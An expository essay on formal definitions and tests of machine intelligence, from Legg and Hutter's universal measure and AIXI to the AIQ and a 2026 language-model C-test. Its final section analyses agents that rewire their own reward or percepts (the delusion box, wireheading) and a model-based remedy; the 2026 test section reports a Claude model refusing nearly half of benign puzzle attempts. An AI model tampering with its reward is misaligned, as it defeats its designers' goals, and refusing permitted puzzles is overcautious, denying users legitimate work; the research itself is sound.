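*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) points out that the score lies between 0 and 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality and the total reward in each environment is also at most 1. It also notes that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. Single tasks add very little to the score. If a game takes 50 bits to describe, perfect play adds at most 2^(−50), or about 10^(−15). If chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect chess adds at most 2^(−1000).

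Nobody can calculate Υ exactly because K is incomputable, and Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter defend their use of an incomputable definition by comparing it with the mathematical definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. No one can check for every regularity, so statisticians test for a large number of them. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

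### Why the weights depend on complexity and not difficulty

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, and the two can differ sharply. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. An environment might have intricate relations between actions and observations but give the same high reward whatever the agent does. Describing that environment takes a long program, yet an agent that does nothing is already optimal.

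Complexity matters because the agent does not know which environment it is in. From its point of view, each environment is a hypothesis, and Occam's razor ranks hypotheses by complexity, whether or not the complicated parts affect reward. Legg and Hutter want agents that use the razor correctly to do better on average, even if they sometimes fail.

They illustrate this with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player keeps a note only by answering "Yes". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says "Yes" every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

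The formula handles this case through its weights. If each note is worth 1/20, saying "No" to the thirteenth note loses 1/20 in an honest game, but in the rigged game it saves the seven notes still to come, worth 7/20. "Yes" therefore scores higher as long as the rigged game has less than a seventh of the honest game's weight, which is the case if the rigged game takes at least three more bits to describe.

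Hibbard objects that Occam's razor is a rule for choosing answers, while the environments in this measure are the questions. Environments with longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. But Hibbard concedes that with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must approach zero as complexity grows. Only a finite list of environments avoids this, and Hibbard proposes one in which complex environments could outweigh simple ones.

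### Two small games

In the 2007 article, the environment sends the agent a percept at the start of each cycle and the agent then acts, so the reward in cycle 2 is the first that can depend on an action.

In the alternation game the agent chooses "up" or "down" and observes nothing except its reward. The reward in cycle k is 2^(−k) if the agent's latest action differs from the one before it, and 0 otherwise. Cycle 2 pays nothing, because the agent has acted only once. An agent that alternates from the start therefore earns

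1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/4

A random agent changes its action half the time and earns 1/8 on average, while an agent that always does the same thing earns 0. Half of the available reward comes in cycle 3, before the agent has any evidence about the rule. Hibbard criticises the measure because lucky early choices in simple environments can count for more than good choices in very difficult ones.

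The slide game requires planning. At the bottom of a playground slide, the agent can rest, which pays 2^(−k−4) in cycle k, or climb, which pays 0. From the top it slides down whatever it does and earns 2^(−k). An agent that always rests earns

1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 + … = 1/32

An agent that climbs whenever it can earns nothing in cycle 2, 1/8 in cycle 3, nothing in cycle 4, 1/32 in cycle 5, and so on:

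1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + … = 1/6

This is the best possible result. Legg and Hutter do not work out the random agent's value here, but it is useful for judging their ranking. Write v · 2^(−k) for what a random agent at the bottom can expect when its next reward falls in cycle k. Half the time it rests, earns 1/16 of the current stake, and faces the same situation with the stake halved. Otherwise it climbs, earns 1/2 of the current stake one cycle later, and faces the same situation with the stake quartered. So

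v = ½ · (1/16 + v/2) + ½ · (1/2 + v/4)

which gives v = 9/20. The game starts in cycle 2, where the stake is 1/4, so the random agent expects 9/80, or about 0.11. That is more than three times as much as always resting.

### Ranking agents

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank a series of agents, beginning with one that acts at random. They expect this agent to score lowest among agents that are not trying to fail, because it exploits no regularity.

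Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low because it does extremely well in one environment with a tiny weight and poorly nearly everywhere else. The formula ranks it below a program that most people would consider less intelligent, one that can only learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111…, because those sequences have much shorter descriptions than chess.

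The next agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the best average 90 percent of the time and a random action otherwise. Legg and Hutter argue that it outscores both the random agent and Deep Blue, because almost every environment has some structure that the agent can use. A learner whose table covers the last two cycles should do better still, since it can discover that alternating brings reward. They rank it below an agent that maximises the sum of its next two estimated rewards and so learns to climb the slide.

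AIXI ranks highest if one removes its discounting and restricts it to environments in E. Its position follows directly from its definition and is the only one in the ranking that Legg and Hutter prove.

The arguments for the other comparisons are plausible, but they rely on phrases such as "in general" and "almost all", and the two games show why they are not proofs. Once the simple table-learner has settled on resting at the bottom of the slide, it climbs only 5 percent of the time, when a random action makes it do so. A policy that behaved this way from the start would earn about 0.04, while the random agent earns 0.11. In the alternation game, a learner that has settled on a favourite action changes its action in only 9.5 percent of cycles, compared with half for the random agent. The learner probably does better in enough other environments to score higher overall, but proving this would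 require calculating the whole sum.

The longer-memory agent can learn to alternate only if it ignores the exact size of the rewards. Legg and Hutter index its table by the last two actions and the last two rewards, and in the alternation game every positive reward is a new number. After two successful changes, the agent is therefore always in a situation that its table has never recorded.

Legg and Hutter leave open where humans would rank. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might score only slightly lower than humans.

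### Lookup tables and economy of resources

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. In John Searle's related thought experiment, the Chinese room, a person follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives perfect answers without understanding any of the symbols. Υ depends only on what an agent does, so either system could earn a high score.

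Legg and Hutter accept that an agent could earn a high score with an absurdly large table instead of a clever algorithm. They care only that it succeeds in a huge range of environments. They argue that the score already reflects understanding if it improves performance in some well-defined situation, and they do not see how to define understanding that has no measurable effect. They give the same answer about consciousness, creativity and emotion.

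The formula guarantees that such tables exist. A table can copy AIXI's choices for the first T cycles and then repeat one action forever. It loses at most the reward that AIXI would have collected after cycle T. Since AIXI's total expected reward is finite, this loss shrinks to zero as T grows. Some finite table therefore scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, although it would be enormous. Even with only two possible percepts, a table covering 100 cycles needs more than 10^30 entries. Anyone who thinks that a table cannot be intelligent must reject the definition, because a table can score almost as high as AIXI without reasoning.

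Another way to exclude the table is to include efficient use of resources in the definition of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines it as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The AI researcher Pei Wang had held this view since the 1990s, and Hibbard finds the case for it convincing.

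Legg and Hutter argue that adding a limit on computational resources to the definition is either superfluous or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources anyway, the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that a rat with human abilities would not seem more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They regard intelligence per unit of computation as an important goal for AI research, but a separate quantity. The score does favor agents that learn from less data, because slow learners miss early rewards.

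The rat example is persuasive for comparing what two agents can do but less helpful for deciding what to build. Wang wants a working definition to guide research, and ranking AIXI at the top gives little guidance on how to work with limited memory and time. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, accepts much of Wang's account but suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would fit better with how people describe animals and human experts.

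How to define intelligence is still an open question. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) assesses six definitions, including reward maximisation, for similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and to benefit from those predictions.

### Is physics computable?

The class E leaves out any world whose probabilities no program can compute. Some people believe we live in such a world, for example because they think free will requires it. Legg and Hutter answer that no law in standard physics is incomputable in this sense. Chaotic and quantum systems can be extremely hard to simulate, but a computer with enough time can calculate their probabilities. An ordinary computer could eventually compute anything a quantum computer can, though the quantum computer may be faster.

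Legg and Hutter expect that if physicists discovered an incomputable process, researchers could base a new version of the score on a stronger model of computation. Even without a new version, an agent that copes with computable environments should do well, because computable theories have described the physical world very accurately so far.

Hibbard raises the opposite worry, that the class is too large. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information and has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations. Such a universe is a finite machine, and Hibbard argues that a measure of intelligence could be finite too.

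### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all optimisation methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, a result known as a "no free lunch" theorem. Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible.

The alternation game, paired with a twin that rewards repeating the last action, shows how the theorem works. An agent that always alternates earns 1/4 in the original and 0 in the twin, while an agent that never changes its action earns the reverse, so each averages 1/8. A learner can do better by changing its action once, checking the reward in cycle 3, and then alternating or repeating, whichever is rewarded. It earns 1/4 in the original and 1/8 in the twin, an average of 3/16.

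If we add every game in which the rule may switch between the two from one cycle to the next, and give all the games equal weight, earlier rewards no longer carry any information about later ones. For each game that rewards alternating in cycle 10, another is identical except that it rewards repeating in cycle 10. The learner's average therefore falls back to 1/8.

Hibbard proved a similar result for a finite version of the Legg-Hutter score, in which the environments are machines that never return to an earlier state. For every machine that gives a certain reward for some action in some state, there is another that differs only in that reward. The agent cannot tell the two machines apart before it reaches that state, and it never returns there. If machines of the same size have equal weight, every agent therefore has the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards.

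Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to Υ because their weights are far from equal. A game with one fixed rule has a short program, while most games that keep switching rules need a program about one bit longer for each cycle, so the learner keeps its advantage. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) similarly argues that, in machine learning, a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from simple data. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how simple real problems are.

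Legg and Hutter allow that some more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, though they knew of none. The lookup-table argument rules out any ceiling below AIXI's score for computable agents as a whole, because finite tables are computable and can come arbitrarily close to that score. Agents of limited size or speed could still have a lower ceiling.

### The case against Occam's razor

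The reply to the no-free-lunch objection works only if simple environments deserve more weight. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by performance across many environments, but they reject the use of Occam's razor to favor simple ones. They find "simplicity" vague, note that people interpret it very differently, and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They add that the modern justification of the razor in statistical learning theory does not assume that the truth is simple.

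The charge of vagueness is only partly fair. K is an exact measure of simplicity once someone has chosen a reference machine, although the choice can change which of two agents scores higher. The second charge is harder to answer, and Legg and Hutter mostly appeal to practice. People generally consider it rational to prefer simple hypotheses, and the correct answer in an intelligence test is the simplest continuation of a pattern. This shows that Occam's razor is part of what we mean by intelligence, but not that using it leads to success in the world. Hibbard gives some support by observing that the weights must eventually shrink as complexity grows, because only finitely many environments fall below any given complexity. But this does not explain why one extra bit of complexity should halve an environment's weight.

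Dominitz and Manski point out that Υ has the form of an expected value in Bayesian decision theory, and they describe two alternatives that need no weights. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst result is best. The minimax-regret rule compares each option with the best possible result in each environment and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Maximin and minimax regret choose differently in the two-world example from AIXI's exploration problem. Over ten steps, "always left" earns 5 in both worlds. "Try right first" earns 4.5 in world A, where the best possible total is 5, and 10 in world B, where the best possible total is 10. Maximin chooses "always left" because its worst total is 5, compared with 4.5 for "try right first". Minimax regret chooses "try right first" because it falls at most 0.5 short of the best possible total, while "always left" can fall 5 short.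 The length of the program for world B doesn't affect this choice, whereas AIXI would stop exploring once that program was four bits longer than the one for world A.

However, neither maximin nor minimax regret can replace the weights in Υ. The class E contains an environment that never gives any reward, so every agent has a worst result of 0 and maximin cannot distinguish between them. For any policy and any n, some sequence of n actions has a probability of at most 2^(−n), and E contains an environment that gives a reward of 1 for exactly that sequence and nothing otherwise. Every agent's regret therefore gets arbitrarily close to 1 in some environments, so minimax regret cannot distinguish between agents either.

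Both rules need a much smaller set of environments to rank agents. Dominitz and Manski hold that choosing this set requires intelligence. In their view, an intelligent decision maker considers a realistic range of possibilities, without ignoring credible information or claiming knowledge it lacks. They concede that "realistic" and "credible" are vague, and that how to interpret them is the central open issue.

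## Turning the definition into a test (1998 to 2026)

Nobody can calculate Υ, so anyone testing a real system has to replace the incomputable parts of the definition with something they can run. The first such test is older than Υ. In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado designed the C-test, a series of letter puzzles like those in IQ tests. They calculated the difficulty of each puzzle instead of estimating it from how many people failed it.

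### Letter puzzles graded by Kt

They measured difficulty with a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that Leonid Levin had introduced in 1973. Levin's Kt charges a program for its running time as well as its length:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ steps(p) : U(p) = x }

A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30, so doubling the running time raises the score as much as adding one bit. Kt is computable because it counts time. Some program spells x out, and its score, say 50, is an upper bound. Any better program must be shorter than 50 bits and finish in fewer than 2^50 steps, so a finite search can find the best one. K puts no such limit on running time. However, the invariance theorem is weaker for Kt. As *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out, it holds only between reference machines that can simulate each other in linear time.

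One C-test item, with complexity 9, begins

a, d, g, j, …

and the answer is m. A short loop generates the series: print a letter, move three places along the alphabet, repeat. Another program could store the four letters and start again from a, but it would have to spell them all out, so it is longer. The designers kept an item only if no program of similar length gave a different next letter. They would reject a, b, b, c, c, for instance. "The nth letter n times" continues it with c, while "one a, then every letter twice" continues it with d, and neither rule is clearly simpler.

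The score weights the share of items a person solves at each difficulty h by h^e, then adds up the results. If e is 0, all difficulties count equally, and someone who solves everything up to difficulty 14 scores twice as much as someone who solves everything only up to 7. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, reports that in preliminary trials people's success was related to the calculated difficulty of the items and to their own IQ results.

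The C-test used a simple machine with three registers, each holding one letter. Even for a 15-symbol program, finding the complexity took more than two trillion program runs, according to Legg and Veness. They also consider the test incomplete because a guess never affects the next letter, so the test doesn't require exploration.

Many people saw Υ, which added interaction, as the natural extension of the C-test, but Hernández-Orallo disagrees. In a letter series, the rule is both the task and the solution, so its complexity measures how hard the puzzle is. But a very complicated interactive environment may have a very simple good policy. He would therefore grade environments by the complexity of the simplest acceptable policy and decide separately how much weight to give each level of difficulty. Legg and Hutter had considered difficulty in this sense and rejected it as a basis for their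 weights.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test that would work for a person, an animal, a machine or an extraterrestrial, at any level of ability and any speed. The examiner should be able to stop the test at any time and still have an estimate, with longer tests giving better estimates. Υ works poorly for a short test because an examiner who samples a few environments may learn almost nothing from them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore restricted which environments the test could use.

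An environment must discriminate between agents and stay responsive to their actions. The heaven-and-hell pair fails the second condition because the first action determines every later reward. An examiner who ran either environment for an hour would learn nothing after the first cycle.

Rewards must also be balanced, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. In the alternation game, a random agent scores 1/8 under Legg and Hutter's rules. If the game also subtracted 2^(−k) for repeating an action in cycle k, an agent that always alternates would still score 1/4, one that never changes would score −1/4, and a random agent would average 0. Without this condition, environments with high rewards raise every agent's score and environments with low rewards lower it, whatever the agents do.

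Υ also leaves out how long an agent takes to choose an action. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define four tests, two of which take time into account, and they replace K with a computable measure of complexity. Two of the four are anytime tests, which use harder environments when the agent does well and easier ones when it does badly. Complex environments count for more than they do in Υ. Because the tests adapt, the tester does not have to decide in advance how to divide a limited session between simple and complex environments.

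In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues gave a prototype of the test to people and to a Q-learning program, and the people did no better than the program. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation and corrects them after every reward. The test environments had only 3, 6 or 9 states, with random connections between them, and rewards and punishments moved through the states along a fixed path.

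Legg and Veness suspect that a few lines of code matched humans because of the test environments, whose simple random patterns suit an algorithm better than a person. They add that environments with a handful of states fall far short of the class of all computable environments. Hernández-Orallo later called the results limited, though he noted that the experiment attracted considerable attention. It seems unlikely that any test on nine states could have shown what people are good at, since almost nothing they know applies there.

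### Random programs as environments

Legg and Veness kept the full range of programs and gave up on calculating complexity. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, draws programs by coin flips, as in Solomonoff's prior, so each program already comes up as often as its weight requires. The estimate is then a plain average over N random programs:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) · [V(π, p₁) + V(π, p₂) + … + V(π, p_N)]

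where V(π, p) is the reward that agent π collects in one trial with program p as the environment. Every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, whereas Υ counts only the shortest.

Legg and Veness wrote the programs in BF, a language with eight symbols in which almost any string is a valid program, and added a ninth symbol that writes a random value. In each cycle the program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which removed about a tenth of them. A random bit determines whether the signs of all the rewards are reversed, so a random agent scores zero, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed. They dropped Υ's cap on total reward because nobody can tell whether a program will stay within it, and the AIQ instead uses trials of fixed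 length without discounting.

The error in the average shrinks only with the square root of N. If an agent's reward per cycle varied between programs with a standard deviation of 50 points, 100 programs would leave a standard error of 5 points and 10,000 would leave 0.5. Legg and Veness used several techniques to reduce the error without running more programs. They sorted programs into groups by features such as length and sampled most heavily from the groups where results varied most, which made the test about four times as efficient. They ran each program once with normal rewards and once with reversed ones, so that lucky and unlucky draws partly cancelled. To compare two agents, they gave both the same programs.

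Trivial environments do not dominate such a sample, because although each short program has a large weight, there are far more long ones. If programs consist of four-bit characters, one of which marks the end, each additional character multiplies the number of programs by 15 and divides the weight of each by 16. The total weight of all programs of a given length therefore falls by only a sixteenth with each added character. In the AIQ sample, almost 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more. Programs under five symbols made dull environments, while Legg and Veness could not understand many of those with 30.

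### MC-AIXI takes the test

The most advanced agent they tested was MC-AIXI, which *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents as the first practical approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI replaces each of AIXI's two impossible calculations with a feasible one.

AIXI plans by examining every possible future up to its horizon. In MC-AIXI's version of tic-tac-toe, which has 9 actions and 19,683 observations, looking just two steps ahead would mean examining over 30 billion branches. MC-AIXI instead simulates a sample of futures, 500 per decision in the main experiments. It averages the rewards that followed each action and simulates the promising actions more often. With enough simulations, the averages approach the true expectimax values.

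AIXI learns by mixing all programs, whereas MC-AIXI mixes only models that predict the next bit from the most recent bits of the history (up to 96). Each model is a tree of conditions, such as "if the last bit was 1 and the one before it was 0, expect a 1 with this probability". Smaller trees get more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor. Context Tree Weighting, a data compression algorithm, computes the average over all the trees exactly, in time per bit proportional to their maximum depth. Restricting the models to these trees makes MC-AIXI less general than AIXI. For example, AIXI could use a manual that appeared in its first few percepts, but MC-AIXI could not, because its models are short trees of recent bits.

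Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. The problems included mazes, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable one, a three-card version of poker, and a Pac-Man game in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. In another problem, Tiger, there is a pot of gold behind one of two doors and a tiger behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the gold, loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening reveals the right door 85 percent of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average, because 0.85 · 10 − 0.15 · 100 = −6.5. If two rounds of listening agree, the chance of being right rises to about 97 percent, and opening the door gains about 6.7 points on average. A good agent therefore listens at least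 twice before opening a door.

MC-AIXI matched or beat two earlier general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all nine problems. But it looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for most discoveries to make up for the reward lost in finding them. Its designers therefore had to make it explore by taking random actions during training, almost always at first and less often later.

On the AIQ test, with trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

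1. Random, with a score of zero.
2. Freq, which picks the action with the best average reward and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), the basic form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI.

Legg and Hutter had argued for a similar ranking in 2007 but could not calculate it, so the AIQ gave that ranking its first numerical support. MC-AIXI also scored higher when it simulated more futures per decision. In shorter trials it ranked lower, because its richer model takes longer to learn, while the other agents kept their order. The results hardly changed when Legg and Veness altered details of the language, but every version they tried was a variation on one reference machine, and a different machine could favour other agents. The evidence is also somewhat circular, since they judged the test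 by whether it ranked agents as they already expected.

### A C-test with language models as the reference machine

In October 2026 the C-test returned in a form meant for systems that may outgrow their examiners. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, replaces the three-register machine with a language model. A "program" is now a phrase in plain English, and its length is the number of bits the model needs to encode it, so familiar phrases are cheap and odd ones are expensive. The difficulty of a series is the cost of the cheapest phrase that lets the model continue it, given the terms already shown, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) the model uses:

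Kt = min over p of [ −log₂ P(p | terms shown) + log₂ tokens ]

One item cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and so on. The examinee sees 13 terms, which include only four of the tastes. Without help, the reference model failed because it returned to "sweet" after the fourth taste instead of continuing to the fifth, umami. Several examinees made the same mistake. The reference model succeeded with the hint "5 basic tastes". The item's difficulty is 41.8 bits, the sum of 31.6 for the hint and 10.2 for the 1,184 tokens the model used.

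This method lets a weak model grade puzzles that a stronger one cannot solve, because following a rule is much easier than discovering it. Gemini 3.6 Flash invented 151 rules and wrote rival explanations for each series. After checks for consistency and ambiguity, 71 items remained. The main reference machine was Qwen3-14B, which is small enough to run on a modest graphics card. It could continue 51 of the 71 series when given a suitable phrase, and those 51 received a difficulty rating.

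Twelve language models then had three attempts at giving the next five terms of each item. Over the 71 items GPT-5.6 Sol got 59 percent of its attempts entirely right, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 57 percent, and the two smallest models about 9 percent. On the 51 graded items success fell steadily with difficulty:

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Six strongest models | All twelve models |
|---|---|---|---|
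| 0–50 | 19 | 98% | 82% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 65% | 45% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 37% | 23% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 19% | 10% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79. The models' estimated abilities also had a correlation of 0.87 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other benchmarks and covers ten of the models.

One of the hardest items, at 303 bits, pairs the colours of snooker balls with numbers. To get the nth number, one multiplies n by the ball's value, squares the result, adds up its digits, adds n, reverses the digits and halves the answer if it is even. The fourth ball is brown and worth 4, so the steps give 16, 256, 13, 17 and 71. None of the 36 attempts was correct, though nearly all continued the colours properly.

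Hernández-Orallo calls the range from 190 to 380 bits a "supra-intelligence window" for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model's fitted success rate there is below one third. The data are too limited to support this name. No people took the test, so it does not show where human ability falls on the scale. The window also contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts, and the margin of error for that rate runs from 3 to 56 percent.

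The scores of some Claude models are also hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts, possibly because its safety filters misclassified cryptic puzzles as attacks. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which seems to have produced about two fifths of the answers credited to Fable. The puzzles are all in English and rely heavily on Western culture. Finally, removing the time term, which distinguishes Kt from K, barely changed the correlation, which was −0.78 without it.

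### Chollet's objection

All these tests measure how well a system performs. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance alone says little about intelligence, because developers can buy it. They can build in knowledge of a task, or supply practice until the system does well. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system earns credit for

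difficulty of generalising to the task / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over a range of tasks. Of two systems that reach the same skill, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

Υ already covers part of this, since slow learners miss early rewards. In the alternation game, an agent that earns nothing until cycle 10 and then plays perfectly collects a total of 1/1,024, when the maximum is 1/4. The size of the penalty depends on how early an environment gives its rewards. The AIQ penalizes slow learning much less. In a trial of 100,000 undiscounted cycles, wasting the first 1,000 lowers the score by about one percent, which helps to explain how a slow learner like MC-AIXI could come first.

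Υ does not penalize prior knowledge. A giant table that copies AIXI's choices scores almost as high as AIXI, although whoever filled in the table did all the work of finding those choices. Legg and Hutter suggested letting agents train on sample environments before the test, and Chollet wants to count that kind of preparation against the agent. Legg and Hutter can answer that they are measuring what an agent can do, however it came to be able to do it. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a finished system could achieve. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how the system will handle a task nobody prepared it for, since high skill on familiar tasks may reflect only the preparation.

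But prior knowledge is difficult to measure. Chollet's formal definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so it is as incomputable as Υ. His benchmark, ARC, avoids the calculation. Each puzzle gives a few worked examples on coloured grids and is meant to require only basic ideas such as objects and counting. Hernández-Orallo objects that the theory plays no part in the test. People design most of the puzzles by hand and grade them by human performance, and AI systems have already saturated several versions.

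Recent tests based on complexity treat knowledge in opposite ways. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, uses mostly binary sequences, which Hernández-Orallo describes as an attempt to remove shared cultural knowledge. His own test keeps that knowledge but assigns a low difficulty to items that rely on it, such as a series of planets or weekdays, because the reference model recognises them too. This corrects for knowledge typical of language models, but not for what a particular examinee saw in training, which Chollet's formula requires.

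## Agents that can falsify their own reward (2011 to 2026)

In a test such as the AIQ, a program computes the reward and the agent receives exactly that number. But an agent in the physical world receives its percepts through cameras, cables and memory chips, all of which it might be able to reach. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could rewrite their own percepts.

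Rewriting a percept is different from exploiting a badly chosen reward. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns that turning in circles works best. That robot receives the reward its designers defined, but they defined it badly. A robot that could rewrite its percepts would not need to move to earn reward, however well they had defined it. Researchers often call this rewriting of percepts wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through an implanted wire.

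### The delusion box and four agents

Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program d for the box. The world responds to the ordinary action with a percept, the box runs d on that percept, and the agent receives the result:

percept received = d(percept sent by the world)

At first d changes nothing. In the coin game, the box would be a pair of goggles. The coins would fall as before, but the player could program the goggles to show a win in every round.

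Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents. All four plan as AIXI does and differ only in their utility functions and in how heavily they weight later steps.

The reward-seeking agent, of which AIXI is an example, can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

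P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists, and if r̄ is 0.9, about 91 percent sure. These bounds are cautious, because an agent with a long horizon would try the box at a much lower probability, just as AIXI tries "right" in the two-world example. If honest work always earns 0.5 and a failed attempt loses one step's reward, an agent with 100 steps left should try the box once P exceeds about 1 percent.

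The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for reaching a goal once, and each step of delay halves it. But it judges from its percepts whether it has reached the goal. Suppose the honest route takes ten steps, while a sequence of three percepts would look like success. Faking success is worth P · 2^(−3) and the honest route at most 2^(−10), so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/128. It gains nothing from the box if the honest route is as short as the fake one.

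The prediction-seeking agent's utility is the number of percepts it predicts correctly. If the true environment has weight 2^(−1000), Solomonoff's method may make about 1,000 errors before it has fully learned that environment. All environments that contain a box might have a combined weight of 2^(−20), so the agent needs only about 20 errors to become confident that its environment has one. It then programs the box to show the same percept forever and makes no more errors.

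The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Its utility is minus the total prior weight of the environments still consistent with its history, measured a fixed number of steps ahead. A percept the agent wrote itself would look the same in every environment with a box, so it rules none of them out. The remaining weight can't fall below 2^(−20) if the box is always on, but the agent can reduce it towards 2^(−1000) by watching the world. It therefore has a reason to leave the box off, except perhaps for brief trials to see how it works.

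Only the knowledge-seeking agent needs percepts that it could not have written itself, because the other three agents get utility from the content of their percepts, which they can write.

However, this agent would be hard to use, since it would cure a disease only if doing so were informative. Oddly, by its definition, watching fair coin tosses is also as good as doing experiments that give one bit of information per step. This is because the hypotheses are deterministic programs, so each toss rules out half of the remaining ones by weight.

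Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" and do not claim to have proved them all as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent assumes that it already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They also assume that the agents have explored enough to believe in the box. This is a substantial assumption because an agent like AIXI explores only when its prior makes exploring seem worthwhile.

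The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also blind themselves when they use the box, because they have to replace what they see. The reward-seeking agent can falsify the reward alone and still observe everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and receive information. They add that if this agent could be destroyed, it would behave much like one whose only aim is to survive, because its reward would already be at the maximum for as long as it existed.

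### Hibbard's remedy: utility over a model of the world

People often care about things they can't currently see. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight while he writes. He judges from his mental model that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he wouldn't want an illusion that hid their real condition from him. Hibbard proposes to build agents in the same way. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, and then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. In symbols,

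u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where h is the history, q is the most probable model given that history, and z is a possible sequence of hidden states in the model. The agent weights the utility of each sequence by its probability.

One of Hibbard's two examples amounts to a lamp that is either on or off. A coin toss decides its state every fourth step, and it stays the same in between. At each step the agent guesses the lamp's next state and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. An agent that watches the lamp is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875.

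The agent also has a delusion box that can make the lamp look on or off. If utility depended on the percept, the agent could make the lamp appear to match every guess and average a utility of 1. In Hibbard's design, utility depends on the lamp's state in the model. An agent that keeps the box on no longer knows that state, so it guesses right only half the time.

| Utility depends on | Watching the lamp | Keeping the box on |
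|---|---|---|
| The percept | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent's model includes the box and the box's effect on what the agent sees, so the agent can predict the fall to 0.5 and leaves the box off.

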